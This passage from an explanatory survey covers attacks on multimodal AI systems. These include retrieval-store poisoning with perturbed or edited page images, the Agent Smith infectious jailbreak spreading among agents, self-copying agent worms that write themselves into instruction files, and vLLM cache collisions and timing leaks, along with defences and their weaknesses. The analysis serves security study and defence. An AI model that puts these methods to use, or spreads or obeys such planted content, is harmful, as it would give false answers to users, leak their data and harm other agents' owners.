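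The retrieval loss falls from 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02 to 0.15 − 0.78 = −0.63. For the hotel question, the attacker's page now scores 0.78 and the right page 0.71, so the system fetches the attacker's page. The question about closing time still brings up the right page. Suppose also that, with the attacker's page in the model's input, the chance of the false hotel answer rises from 1% to 50% and the chance of the correct closing time stays at 90%. The generation loss then falls from 4.71 to 0.80, and the combined loss from 4.67 to −0.46.

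The loss doesn't include the right page's score, so the attacker raises his own page's similarity as far as he can and hopes that is enough. If the right page had scored 0.80, his page would have come second, and a system that fetches only one page would not have fetched it. Questions with no good answer in the store should therefore be the easiest to hijack.

### False answers to chosen questions

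Shereen and colleagues studied a targeted attack, which spreads false answers to one or a few questions, and a universal attack, which makes the system useless by causing it to give every user the same refusal. In the universal attack every question is a target, so the sums over $Q^-$ disappear.

The experiments used one store of 1,000 page images about artificial intelligence, with 100 questions, and another of 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports, with 52 questions. The three retrievers were CLIP-L, a version of CLIP, which was not designed for documents, and ColPali and GME, which are newer and much better at finding pages. Three small VLMs answered the questions: SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B. The perturbation budget was 8/255, the same as for Visual Memory Injection.

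The table shows how often the attacker's page came first in the AI store when the attacker had the weights of both the retriever and the VLM. The ranges cover the three VLMs.

| Questions attacked | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Two unrelated questions, with different answers | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Five related questions, with the same answer | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
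| All | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

In the targeted attacks, the system never fetched the page for an unrelated question, so colleagues asking about other things would have seen nothing odd. Each one-question figure comes from only five attempts, so 60% means three successes. In the sustainability store, the page ranked first in every one-question attempt with all three retrievers.

To measure control over the answer separately, Shereen and colleagues gave the VLM the attacker's page whether or not the retriever had chosen it. They scored how closely the answer resembled the attacker's, with 1 for an exact match. In the one-question attack, average scores were 0.89–1.00 with CLIP-L, 0.97–1.00 with GME and 0.55–0.80 with ColPali. A score of 0.55 is weak evidence of control, because a false answer resembles a true one on the same subject, and even pages that had failed to transfer from other models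 scored about 0.46. With ColPali, the search had trouble finding a page that would both be retrieved and control the answer.

### Useless answers to every question

The universal attack reliably met the retrieval condition only with CLIP-L. CLIP-L places images in one region of its numerical space and text in another, so an attacker can move one image towards the text region until it is closer to every question than any real page is. ColPali and GME mix pages and questions together, so no single spot is close to all the questions. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) exploited the same separation in stores that pair images with captions. With access to every model in the system, the attack reduced the system's accuracy to 0% by adding one image-caption pair.

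CLIP-L was also poor at document search before any attack. It put the right page first for 21% of the test questions in the AI store, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. An organisation that chose its retriever for accuracy would probably have avoided CLIP-L, which was the most exposed to the universal attack.

ColPali can still be attacked. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) added one altered screenshot to a store of about 1.2 million Wikipedia pages. ColPali ranked it in the top ten for 26.4% of questions the attacker hadn't used to optimise it, and first for about 10%. DSE, another document retriever, ranked it in the top ten for 41.9%. Zhuang and colleagues allowed visible damage to the page, optimised it on about 30,000 questions and didn't try to control the answer. Shereen and colleagues'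 page had to look almost unchanged, be retrieved and control the answer, so ColPali's perfect record in their test partly reflects these limits on the attacker.

The altered screenshots worked better in some document stores than in others. When Zhuang and colleagues moved one to stores with different subjects, ColPali ranked it in the top five for 37% of questions in one store but for none in a store of French documents.

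### An attacker who doesn't know the models

Shereen and colleagues also tried several black-box methods. Pages they perturbed using other models never reached the top five. Optimising against several models at once helped only if the group included the ones the target system used. In that case, the one-question attack put the page first every time with CLIP-L, 40% of the time with ColPali and never with GME.

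Asking an image generator to draw a suitable page worked better. Pages from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60–100% of one-question attempts but had little influence on the answers. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20–40%, but their average answer scores were 0.63–0.88. These pages contained readable text, which both the retrievers and the VLMs could use. The results are too uneven for the attack to be dependable, but with some luck an outsider could use it to falsify the answer to one question.

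No black-box method achieved the universal attack. Pages from image generators and pages made on other models never reached the top five results for any question. When the attacker's group of models happened to include the target models, the page came first for 7% of questions with CLIP-L and for none with ColPali or GME.

This makes the universal attack a smaller risk than its name suggests. One page could deny service to everyone who uses the store, but the attacker would need to know both the retriever and the VLM, and an outsider often knows neither. The attack would also be easy to detect, because every user would get the same refusal and the operator would find the same page behind each one. An attack that plants a false answer to one question is much harder to notice, and it is the one that partly worked without access to the weights.

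Still, keeping the choice of models secret is weak protection if the models are popular and have public weights. CLIP-L had 7.2 million downloads in one month in 2025. An attacker can prepare a page for a likely combination of models and find out later whether the guess was right.

An attacker without the model's weights can also meet the generation condition with written commands. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put commands into 191 documents and gave the documents to six models as text and as page images. Qwen3-VL-8B followed a command to replace its answer with a fixed phrase in 78% of the page-image tests, and none of the other five did so in much more than 1%. On average, the models followed commands less often in images than in text, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still followed a milder command, to add a marker to its answer, 47% of the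 time. The study gave the documents directly to the models, so an attacker who wants to disrupt every answer would still need a page that the system fetches for every question.

### Three defences against the added page

Shereen and colleagues tested their defences against white-box attacks. One defence was to fetch five pages instead of one, which gives the VLM other evidence to use. With CLIP-L and SmolVLM, this cut the answer scores of both the targeted and universal attacks from above 0.9 to about zero. An adaptive attacker, who optimised for a five-page system and practised on a tenth of the store, brought the scores back up to 0.57 and 0.54. With GME, the targeted attack's score fell from 0.56 to below zero, and the adaptive attack did no better. Fetching more pages doesn't guarantee safety, as Shereen and colleagues conclude, but it can help a lot when the retriever is good.

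They also used a VLM as a judge to check whether the fetched page was relevant to the question, whether the answer agreed with the page, and whether the answer addressed the question. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B or InternVL3-2B as judge, attacks passed each check at most 3% of the time on average. SmolVLM was far more lenient and accepted the page as relevant in 63% of targeted attacks. When the attacker optimised the page against a particular judge, that judge approved it 79–100% of the time, but other judges approved it no more often than before.

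In Shereen and colleagues' own results, a competent judge unknown to the attacker catches nearly every attack, so their conclusion that a judge doesn't make the system more robust seems too harsh. However, the defence tests may have been easy. Failed attacks in them often scored below zero, whereas failed attacks with a plausible false answer had scored about 0.46. This suggests that the defence tests used the fixed refusal as the attacker's answer throughout. Any competent judge can detect that a refusal doesn't answer the question, but a wrong hotel allowance would be harder to catch.

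The remaining defence was to have another model rephrase each question before the search, in case the attack depended on exact wording. CLIP-L and GME fetched the attacker's page about as often as before, while ColPali's rate in the targeted attack fell to 20%. Shereen and colleagues report that rephrasing didn't change the attacker's control over the answer. But in their detailed results, the average score for the targeted attack fell from 0.87 with the original questions to 0.60 with the rephrased ones. The target answer also seems to have changed, so it's hard to know how much of that drop is due to the rephrasing. Ha and colleagues also found rephrasing ineffective against their attacks.

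A system could instead write a separate answer from each fetched page and keep the answer that most pages support. Shereen and colleagues acknowledge that this would easily detect a single added page, but would make the system slower and possibly less accurate. It would also work badly for facts that appear on only one page. Each question in the AI store had exactly one relevant page, and a majority vote could reject that page as easily as the attacker's.

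### Vis-Poison and pictures that show something false

Perturbed pages work best when the attacker has the model's weights, and a filter can look for written commands. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that needs neither weights nor written commands. The attacker edits what a picture shows. In one example, the book in Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul is replaced with a sword, so that a model relying on the picture would give the wrong answer about what he is holding.

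One model plans a small edit that would make the wrong answer true, an image editor carries it out, and another model checks the result. About 73% of the edits passed this check on the first try, and the tests used only those. Liang and colleagues added 1,260 edited pictures, each aimed at one question, to stores of up to 30,000 photographs. In the largest stores, the system fetched the edited picture and gave the attacker's answer in 40–65% of cases, depending on the models and the store. All six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were similarly vulnerable. Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, it gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average when shown the edited one.

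Standard checks caught few of these pictures. A forgery detector blocked 4% of a sample. Some systems caption each image and search the captions, but a caption tends to describe the whole scene and omit the altered detail, so a jailbreak filter combined with a web-based fact check blocked only 23% of the captions. Fetching three pictures instead of one reduced the attack's success rate from 71% to 63%.

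Vis-Poison makes targeted false answers a realistic black-box threat, including for systems built on closed commercial models. Resizing and compression should weaken this attack less than they weaken a perturbation, because the false detail is large enough to see. But each edited picture targets only one question, so the method doesn't make the universal attack practical.

The success rates probably overstate the danger to a well-stocked document store. Liang and colleagues used general collections of everyday photographs, so the edited Rembrandt competed with few relevant images and apparently not with the original painting. A company's store normally contains the genuine page. In *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a fictional saleswoman stored a fake sales report alongside her manager's real one. Microsoft's Copilot presented both, with links, which would have made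 most readers suspicious. The attack succeeded once the fake report included an instruction to disregard other documents. These were text documents, but a forged page image would also have to compete with the real page whenever the system retrieves both.

### Who can add pages to a store

In many companies, any employee can add a document that colleagues' assistants will use. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* demonstrates this with a Word file that one employee shared with another. Copilot used the file to answer the second employee's question even though he hadn't accepted it and didn't know it existed. Zenity warns that guest accounts may allow the same attack, which would let contractors and suppliers carry it out too. Insiders may also know which models the company uses, and Shereen and colleagues' attacks worked best with that knowledge. Insiders' main disadvantage is that the system may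 name them as the author, as Copilot did in Zenity's demonstration.

Deleting the document may not end the problem immediately, since RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a deleted file could still affect Copilot's answers. Someone who can edit only captions may also be able to do harm, because *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) describes attacks that change the text stored with an image but not the image itself. An agent that saves pictures to its own album creates another store of this kind.

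Suppliers can contribute pages without an account if a company imports their manuals, invoices or reports. An employee may look through a PDF first, but *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines files whose machine-readable text differs from the visible page. Storing pages as images largely avoids this problem, because the model gets a picture of the visible page, but the image could still contain a perturbation too faint for the employee to notice. A system that makes its own page images from a supplier's PDF may resize or compress them, which could weaken the perturbation. Shereen and colleagues added finished images directly and didn't test compression. Keeping suppliers' files in a separate store would limit which questions they can affect.

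Attackers who publish public web pages can reach the most people, because many systems collect their documents from the internet. They usually know the least about the models, but they may not need to know much. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot dog eating skill, with himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact. His page was plain text with no hidden commands, and there was presumably no genuine page on the subject to compete with it.

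## An image that spreads from agent to agent

If agents keep their own albums of pictures and show them to each other, a harmful picture can spread from one agent to another, whereas a poisoned page in a document store does harm only when the software fetches it from that store. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced this attack in *Agent Smith* and called it an infectious jailbreak. In their main simulations, the attacker put one perturbed picture into the album of one agent out of 256. After 24 rounds of conversation, more than 99% of the agents had produced harmful text that nobody had asked for.

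The simulations had no human users. If each agent worked for a different person, as a phone assistant does, those people would be the victims, and most of them would never have interacted with the attacker.

### How the picture gets passed on

Each agent in the simulation has a VLM, a memory of its last three exchanges, an album of up to ten pictures, and a retriever that picks pictures from the album. The agents have different names and personalities, but they all use the same VLM, usually LLaVA-1.5, and the same retriever, CLIP.

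In each round, the software randomly splits the agents into pairs of one questioner and one answerer. The questioner writes a short plan based on its recent conversations, and the retriever fetches the picture that best matches the plan. The questioner sends the answerer the picture and a question about it. The answerer replies and saves the picture in its own album, which drops its oldest picture when full. Pictures therefore travel only from questioner to answerer.

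The attacker's picture needs three properties, and it needs them whatever the agents have talked about before:

1. If the picture is in a questioner's album, the retriever always fetches it.
2. A questioner that sees the picture asks the attacker's harmful question.
3. An answerer that receives the picture with that question gives the attacker's harmful answer.

The first property spreads the picture, and the other two do the damage. To find such a picture, Gu and colleagues recorded 512 exchanges among 64 uninfected agents and looked for a perturbation that worked across all of them. The search minimised

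$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \mathcal{L}_Q + \mathcal{L}_A$$

with one loss for each property: retrieval, question and answer. One version of the attack used a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 16/255. In another, only a border 6 or 8 pixels wide could change, but without any limit.

The losses closely resemble the retrieval and generation losses for a poisoned page, but here retrieving the image also delivers it to the next victim.

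### The spread equation

Let $c$ be the share of agents that have the picture in their albums (the carriers). Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier asking the question passes the picture to an uninfected partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round.

With $N$ agents, there are $N/2$ conversations per round. The chance that the questioner in a conversation is a carrier and the answerer isn't is $c(1-c)$, so a round creates about $\frac{N}{2}\beta c(1-c)$ new carriers. Dividing by $N$ and subtracting the carriers that recover gives

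$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

At the start, almost every partner is uninfected, and each carrier asks the questions half the time. It therefore infects about $\beta/2$ others per round. If this is more than $\gamma$, the number of carriers grows. Growth slows as uninfected partners become scarcer, and it stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at

$$c = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

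If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, carriers lose the picture at least as fast as they pass it on, and it dies out no matter how many agents had it at first. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the picture settles at 75% of agents, but if $\gamma$ rises to 0.4, it disappears.

When the picture does spread, the time it takes to get from one carrier to a share $c_T$ of the agents is

$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta - 2\gamma - c_T\beta}\right]$$

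In the worst case, carriers always pass the picture on and never lose it ($\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$). The picture then reaches 90% of $N$ agents in $2(\ln N + \ln 9)$ rounds, which is about 32 for a million agents and only 46 for a billion.

These times are somewhat too short, because the equation treats the spread as continuous. In the simulated system, a newly infected agent can't infect anyone until the next round, so the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average. Counting round by round gives 38 rounds for a million agents and 55 for a billion. The time still grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of agents.

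### What happened in the simulations

Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it produced the attacker's text exactly. By round 16, 88–94% of the 256 agents had done so at least once, depending on the perturbation and on how varied the conversations were. An attacker who had to infect agents one per round would have reached only 16 by then.

The paper is best known for its simulation of a million agents, and it reports that nearly all of them were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. A figure caption says the attack began with one agent, but the main text says the researchers put the picture into 1,024 albums to save computing time. The main text must be right, because a picture starting from one carrier would have reached only about 24% of a million agents by round 31, even if carriers always passed it on. The extra carriers gave the attack a head start of about 17 rounds. One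 infected agent could still be enough to infect a million, but it would take longer than 27 to 31 rounds.

An agent with a small album should lose the picture sooner, so album size is a natural variable to test. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the perturbation.

| Album size | Infected at least once by round 16 | Infected in round 16 | First round with 90% infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
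| 2 | 68–78% | 44–56% | 23–24 |
| 6 | 91–94% | 86–90% | 16–18 |
| 10 | 86–94% | 78–90% | 17–18 |

An album of two pictures slowed the spread but didn't stop it. Infection passed 90%, which is worrying because the equation predicts that it would level off at 50%. An agent receives a new picture only when it is the answerer, about every second round, so a picture should last about four rounds in an album of two. That makes $\gamma$ about 0.25, which gives the 50% figure when $\beta = 1$. The prediction probably fails because $\gamma$ isn't constant. Once many agents are infected, the new picture that should push out the harmful one is often another copy of it. A defence that only just meets the condition $\beta \le 2\gamma$ when infections are rare might therefore prevent an outbreak but fail to end one.

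Gu and colleagues also had the software randomly resize, flip and compress pictures. The attack still reached about 90% of agents, though the infection rate then fluctuated. However, they had included the same distortions in their search and allowed larger perturbations, up to 32/255 or a border of 16 pixels. In another test, half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP, and nearly all of both kinds became infected. The attacker had optimised the picture on both models, so the test shows that one picture can work on two known models but provides little evidence about transfer to an unknown one.

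Some attacks with smaller perturbations failed even though the picture spread. With a border of only 4 pixels, it still moved quickly from album to album, but many carriers didn't produce the attacker's exact text. Some wrote something similar or added irrelevant words. This can happen because the retriever determines whether the picture moves on, while the VLM determines what the agent says about it.

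The researchers also tried a picture with readable instructions for agents to say the harmful text and fetch the picture again. It infected no agents, and neither did a text message with similar instructions. That result is out of date, since commercial models in 2026 often follow readable instructions in images. In another test, nearly all agents produced a harmful tool call before round 24, but the tool was a placeholder that did nothing.

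### Cowpox: a harmless picture that spreads faster

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that satisfies $\beta \le 2\gamma$. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed using another image to counter the malicious one. Their defence needs control of only a few agents, which is useful in a network where most agents belong to other people.

A defending agent takes part in conversations as usual, but also uses a language model to check whether its own answers look harmful. If one does, the agent makes a "cure" by perturbing either the harmful picture or a harmless one it has seen before, until the retriever ranks the result above the harmful picture when the recent conversation contains the attacker's text. It then swaps the cure into its album and passes it on like any other picture. An infected agent that receives the cure may still have the harmful picture, but it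 now retrieves the cure instead, behaves normally and spreads the cure to others.

Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a cured questioner converts an infected partner, and $\eta$ the chance that an infected questioner converts a cured one. Wu and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon > \eta$, the infected share eventually falls to zero. They assume for simplicity that agents remember all their conversations and never recover by themselves.

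The Cowpox tests used the same kind of simulation, with four defending agents out of 128. The defence lowered peak infection from 99–100% to 55–78%, and by round 50 at most about 3% of agents were still infected. Using 16 defending agents instead of four lowered the peak to about 40%. The defence worked even though a single check by the detector was right only 84.7% of the time, because defending agents usually saw the harmful picture several times and had several chances to catch it.

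Cowpox acts late, however. By round 32, 84–92% of agents had already been infected at least once. A quick recovery helps a lot if infection means an offensive reply, but recovering 20 rounds later doesn't help if the agent has already deleted its owner's files.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. In round 65, he took the cure, perturbed it further so that the retriever would rank his version higher, and released it. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender always has the advantage here, because the attacker's picture has to be retrieved and also make the VLM produce harmful text, whereas the cure only has to be retrieved. This is a good argument that a better cure exists, but the defender also has to find it before the damage is done, each time the attacker tries again.

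An attacker who got past the detector could keep the defending agents from ever making a cure. The tests used obviously harmful text. If the picture instead made agents recommend a particular share, as in Visual Memory Injection, the detector might miss the attack.

### Removing the picture from each album

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the Agent Smith and Cowpox experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and three other VLMs. In its cross-model comparison, 95–100% of the agents protected by Cowpox still became infected at some point. The cure also crowded out other pictures, and in the LLaVA-1.5 tests the variety of pictures that agents fetched over 64 rounds was about 40–60% of normal. An agent that keeps fetching the cure no longer says anything harmful, but it isn't much use for discussing other pictures. Wu and colleagues had already mentioned monotonous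 conversations as a limitation.

Ma and colleagues have each agent inspect its own album instead. Before talking to others, the agent simulates conversations between several invented characters. Different characters should fetch different pictures and say different things, so if they all fetch the same picture and talk about the same thing, the agent is probably infected. If its behaviour has changed suddenly, it deletes the newest picture. Otherwise it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each part to narrow down where the harmful picture is.

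With this defence, no more than 5.47% of agents ever became infected, and in many tests none did. This was partly because the agents inspected their albums before the first conversation, when only four of the 128 had the picture. In a separate test that started with many more infected albums, the method removed 97.7% of the harmful pictures but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones.

The results on other models need some caution. The paper reports infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP that are identical to the second decimal place, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

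Another practical drawback is that every agent has to run the defence, which takes extra computing time and every owner's cooperation. The defence also relies on the retriever fetching the harmful picture nearly all the time. An attacker could try a picture that the retriever fetches only when the conversation turns to a topic such as travel. It would spread more slowly, but the simulated conversations would look more varied.

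### Random partners, shared models and automatic forwarding

All three of these studies use the same artificial world, and it suits the attacker well.

With random pairing, a carrier constantly meets new agents, but real agents mostly work with the same few partners. If six agents only ever talk to each other, the picture can infect all six and go no further. To reach a second group, it has to be fetched by an agent that belongs to both groups while that agent is talking to the second. The spread then depends much less on the total number of agents than on the number of these links between groups.

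The agents also share a VLM and a retriever. Suppose that only a share $f$ of agents can catch the picture and pass it on. If $c$ now means the share of these susceptible agents that carry it, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{f\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

and the picture dies out if $f\beta \le 2\gamma$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it settles at 75% when every agent is susceptible but disappears when only one in five is. A mix of models can therefore protect even the vulnerable agents, because they meet each other less often.

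The spread itself depends on the mix of retrievers. Agents with different VLMs but the same retriever could still pass the picture to each other without saying anything harmful, much as the carriers did in the failed attacks with narrow borders. The picture has to be retrieved for almost any plan. This is the same problem as getting one page retrieved for every question, which Shereen and colleagues managed only with CLIP-L. Their result suggests that CLIP accounts for some of Agent Smith's success, but it doesn't prove that agents with newer retrievers are safe, because an album of ten pictures is easier to dominate than a store of a thousand pages.

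The simulation's least realistic assumption is probably that every questioner fetches a picture and sends it in every conversation. Most agents today exchange mainly text, and if an agent describes a picture in words instead of sending it, the perturbation is lost. If agents send a picture in only one conversation out of ten, $\beta$ can't be higher than 0.1. The picture then dies out if carriers lose it, on average, at least once every 20 rounds.

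The simulation's assumption that agents discard old pictures favours the defender, though, because a real agent may keep its files indefinitely. With $\gamma$ near zero, even a picture that agents rarely forward will keep spreading slowly until someone removes it. A slow outbreak gives people who are monitoring the agents more time to notice it.

### Tests on more realistic networks

Since 2025, researchers have tested attacks on systems with a fixed structure in which agents have different jobs. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used malicious pop-ups on web pages, which fooled single agents in 60–77% of trials but never got any of three multi-agent systems to do serious damage. In the case the paper examined closely, the web-browsing agent accepted the malicious instruction, but the instruction never reached the file-managing agent.

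The fall to zero exaggerates the protection, because the two tests had different goals. An attack on a single agent only had to make it click the pop-up or give a wrong answer, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to make it carry out an action such as deleting a file. The protection also didn't last when Liang, Yin and colleagues planned their attacks around how each system passed on its work, and 40–78% of those attacks succeeded. They were designed to steer an instruction along a path to one powerful agent, rather than to infect as many agents as possible.

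Agents with different roles can also correct errors that begin with an image. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a coordinating agent and six specialists answered questions about photographs. Altering the inputs did less damage than interfering with the agents' reasoning, partly because other agents often corrected the mistakes. Still, more than half of the successful attacks of all types led several agents to make the same mistake.

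Attacks that actually copy themselves have advanced mainly in text. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. The attack embedded itself in an agent's permanent instruction files, then made the agent pass it on to others. Across five models, 63% of attempts completed the full cycle of embedding, running and spreading, and some chains reached five agents in a row, the most the test allowed.

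The instructions spread further when agents could pass them on unchanged. Chains averaged 4.1 steps when agents shared a link and 4.8 when they shared a software package, but only 3.0 when they had to rewrite the instructions, because the wording became vaguer with each copy. An image file should behave more like the link, since an agent can forward it without rewriting anything, although a messaging service may compress it on the way.

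Zhang, Wei and colleagues also projected the spread among 40,000 agents, using an equation much like the one for Agent Smith. If each agent had five contacts per cycle and owners cleaned up 5% of infections per cycle, about 95% or more of the agents would end up infected. Even if owners cleaned up half of the infections each cycle, 37–58% would. The projection again assumes that agents mix freely and are equally exposed. The researchers acknowledge that real networks would slow the spread, because other messages distract the agents, owners change the default settings and people may notice odd requests. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox, so that they couldn't change their own permanent files, stopped the attack completely. None of the 50 real users' configurations that the researchers found online had sandboxing switched on.

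*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks spreading over several steps in three other open-source frameworks, also through files that agents use as memory. Its proposed defences include keeping free-form summaries out of trusted long-term memory, so that an agent can't come to trust a claim just because it has read it.

The results that give the most reason for scepticism come from Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*. They distinguish attacks like Agent Smith, in which the software copies the harmful content automatically, from ideas that spread because agents are persuaded to repeat them. They tested the second kind on teams of six coding agents. An idea about AI dominating humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideas rarely spread far when the infected agent could reach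 the rest of the team only through one other agent. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

Such a warning is not a reliable defense against a perturbed picture. The warning works because the agent reads the message and decides whether to adopt it. In Agent Smith, the retriever picks the picture and the software sends it, without any decision by the agent. A better model wouldn't change either step. It might refuse to output the harmful text but could still pass the picture to agents that would output it.

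None of these newer tests released a perturbed picture among agents that were free to choose whether to forward it. A large fleet of identical agents that exchange camera images automatically, such as one company's delivery robots, would come closest to the conditions in Agent Smith. In many other fleets, the agents are likely to use a common store. The attacker then wouldn't need the picture to spread from agent to agent, because one copy in the store would reach every agent that fetches it.

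## Images that exploit the server all users share

In most of the attacks so far, the victim's own model or agent had to process the attacker's image. An attack on the serving software can harm anyone whose requests run on the same server as the attacker's. The best-documented examples concern vLLM, an open-source program that many organisations use to run one model for many people at once.

### Two pictures with the same fingerprint

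vLLM stores the results of processing an image so that it can reuse them if the same image arrives again. To recognise the image, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Identical data always produce the same hash, and different data should almost never do so.

OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains what went wrong in the flaw known as CVE-2025-46722. vLLM computed the hash from the raw pixel values alone and left out the image's width and height. Take the six greyscale values 0, 255, 0, 255, 0, 255, where 0 is black and 255 is white. They can form two different pictures:

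$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 255 & 0 \\ 255 & 0 & 255 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 255 \\ 0 & 255 \\ 0 & 255 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 2×3 checkerboard and a 3×2 picture with a black stripe beside a white one have the same six pixel values when read row by row, so vLLM gave them the same hash. A 30×100 and a 100×30 image could match in the same way.

In some images, each pixel value refers to an entry in a list of colours. vLLM left this list out of the hash, along with the width and height, so two such images could look quite different and still have the same hash. Video had the same problem, but audio did not.

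The flaw affected versions from 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. The advisory recommends hashing the dimensions, colour mode, format and colour list along with the pixels. The hashed data for the two small pictures would then differ, because one begins with "2, 3" and the other with "3, 2".

### What a wrong match could do to another user

Suppose the attacker sends the checkerboard and the server stores the results. Another user then sends the stripes. The server finds a matching hash, reuses the stored results, and answers a question about the stripes as if the picture were a checkerboard. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes this as poisoning the cache. (Red Hat is a software company that includes vLLM in its products.)

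The advisory warns that an attacker could deliberately make two images with different meanings and the same hash. They could then publish the harmless one and send the other to the server. Inspecting the published image wouldn't help its users, because nothing would be wrong with it.

However, every pixel value has to match, in the same order. To interfere with a stranger's private photograph, the attacker would need an exact copy, and even then he could only split the same pixels into rows of a different width, which usually produces a scrambled picture. The realistic victims are therefore people who send a picture that he made or could predict. Their requests must also reach the same server while the stored results are still there. If a website or app resizes the picture first, the pixels no longer match.

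The advisory also mentions data leaks. In principle, an attacker could receive results that the server had stored for someone else's picture. But the attacker would already need to know all of the picture's pixel values, so he would learn little except that somebody had sent it.

These harms are possible but unconfirmed. The advisory shows that different images could have the same hash, but it reports no test in which one user's image changed another user's answer.

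This helps explain the moderate severity score of 4.2 out of 10. The score is based on the attack being difficult, requiring an account, and doing limited damage to confidentiality and availability but none to integrity, meaning the correctness of data. The integrity rating is hard to defend, because a user whose question is answered about the wrong picture has received corrupted data.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the flaw a high score of 7.3, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident centre. NVD assumed that the attack was easy, needed no account and did some damage to integrity. Under the public scoring formula, changing the integrity rating alone would raise the lower score only from 4.2 to 5.0, so most of the disagreement is about how hard the attack is. The lower score seems more accurate on that point.

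### Response times that reveal what others sent

An earlier vLLM flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, let specially written text prompts collide in the prefix cache, which stores results for the beginnings of requests. But a prefix cache can leak information even when no prompts collide.

A server begins its answer sooner when it can reuse stored keys and values for the start of a prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can use this difference in timing to find out what another user wrote.

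Suppose a user asks for help with an email to "my manager John Doe" about a confidential project. The attacker sends requests with the same opening but different names, and measures how long each answer takes to start. The answer starts slightly earlier when the name is right, because the server can reuse more of its stored results, whereas it has to compute everything from a wrong name onward. The attacker then keeps the right name and starts guessing the next detail.

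The attack is harder than it sounds because vLLM stores results in blocks, which held 16 tokens in these experiments. The attacker sees no difference until he has guessed a whole block correctly. The attack should therefore work best on standard forms and templates, where he knows everything except the secret.

Pennas and colleagues found that the time difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It shrank on faster hardware and almost disappeared on a busy server, where waiting in the queue took much longer than the computation.

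To estimate how much personal information there is to steal, they ran detection software on three collections of chat prompts and found some in 19–27% of the prompts. When they hid that information, a language model could guess it in 23–53% of the affected prompts. These figures measure how guessable the information is, not how often a timing attack would succeed against a live service. They may also overstate how much of it is secret, since one of the paper's examples of personal information is a request to summarise an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

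The test prompts contained only text, although some of the models can read images. The attack would probably work differently with images, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash and an attacker couldn't guess a picture piece by piece. He could only check whether someone had sent the same opening text followed by an exact copy of a file he already had. That could still be useful to an employer trying to find out who has a leaked document.

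A cache match might be easier to detect with an image than with a short text, because the server saves more work. In *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, Papaioannou and Doudali (2026) found that requests with images typically took up between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens in the cache. *Shape and Substance* (2026) reports that processing an image can itself leak how visually complex the image is. But that study concerns models running on a local computer, where the attacker can observe the hardware, rather than on a shared server.

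### Isolating users, or only suspicious prompts

The simplest remedy is never to reuse one user's results for another. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates its cache by organisation, Anthropic by workspace and Amazon by account. A stranger therefore shouldn't be able to probe these caches, but a colleague might. vLLM shares its cache among all users by default. After a timing flaw, CVE-2025-46570, was disclosed, vLLM's developers added an optional "cache salt", a value that becomes part of the cache key, so that only requests with the same salt can share results.

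Isolation slows responses when many users' requests begin with the same long instructions, because the server has to process those instructions again for each user. CacheSolidarity, the system that Pennas and colleagues propose, achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than full isolation. When users repeated their own prompts but those prompts had little in common with other users' prompts, isolation added almost no delay.

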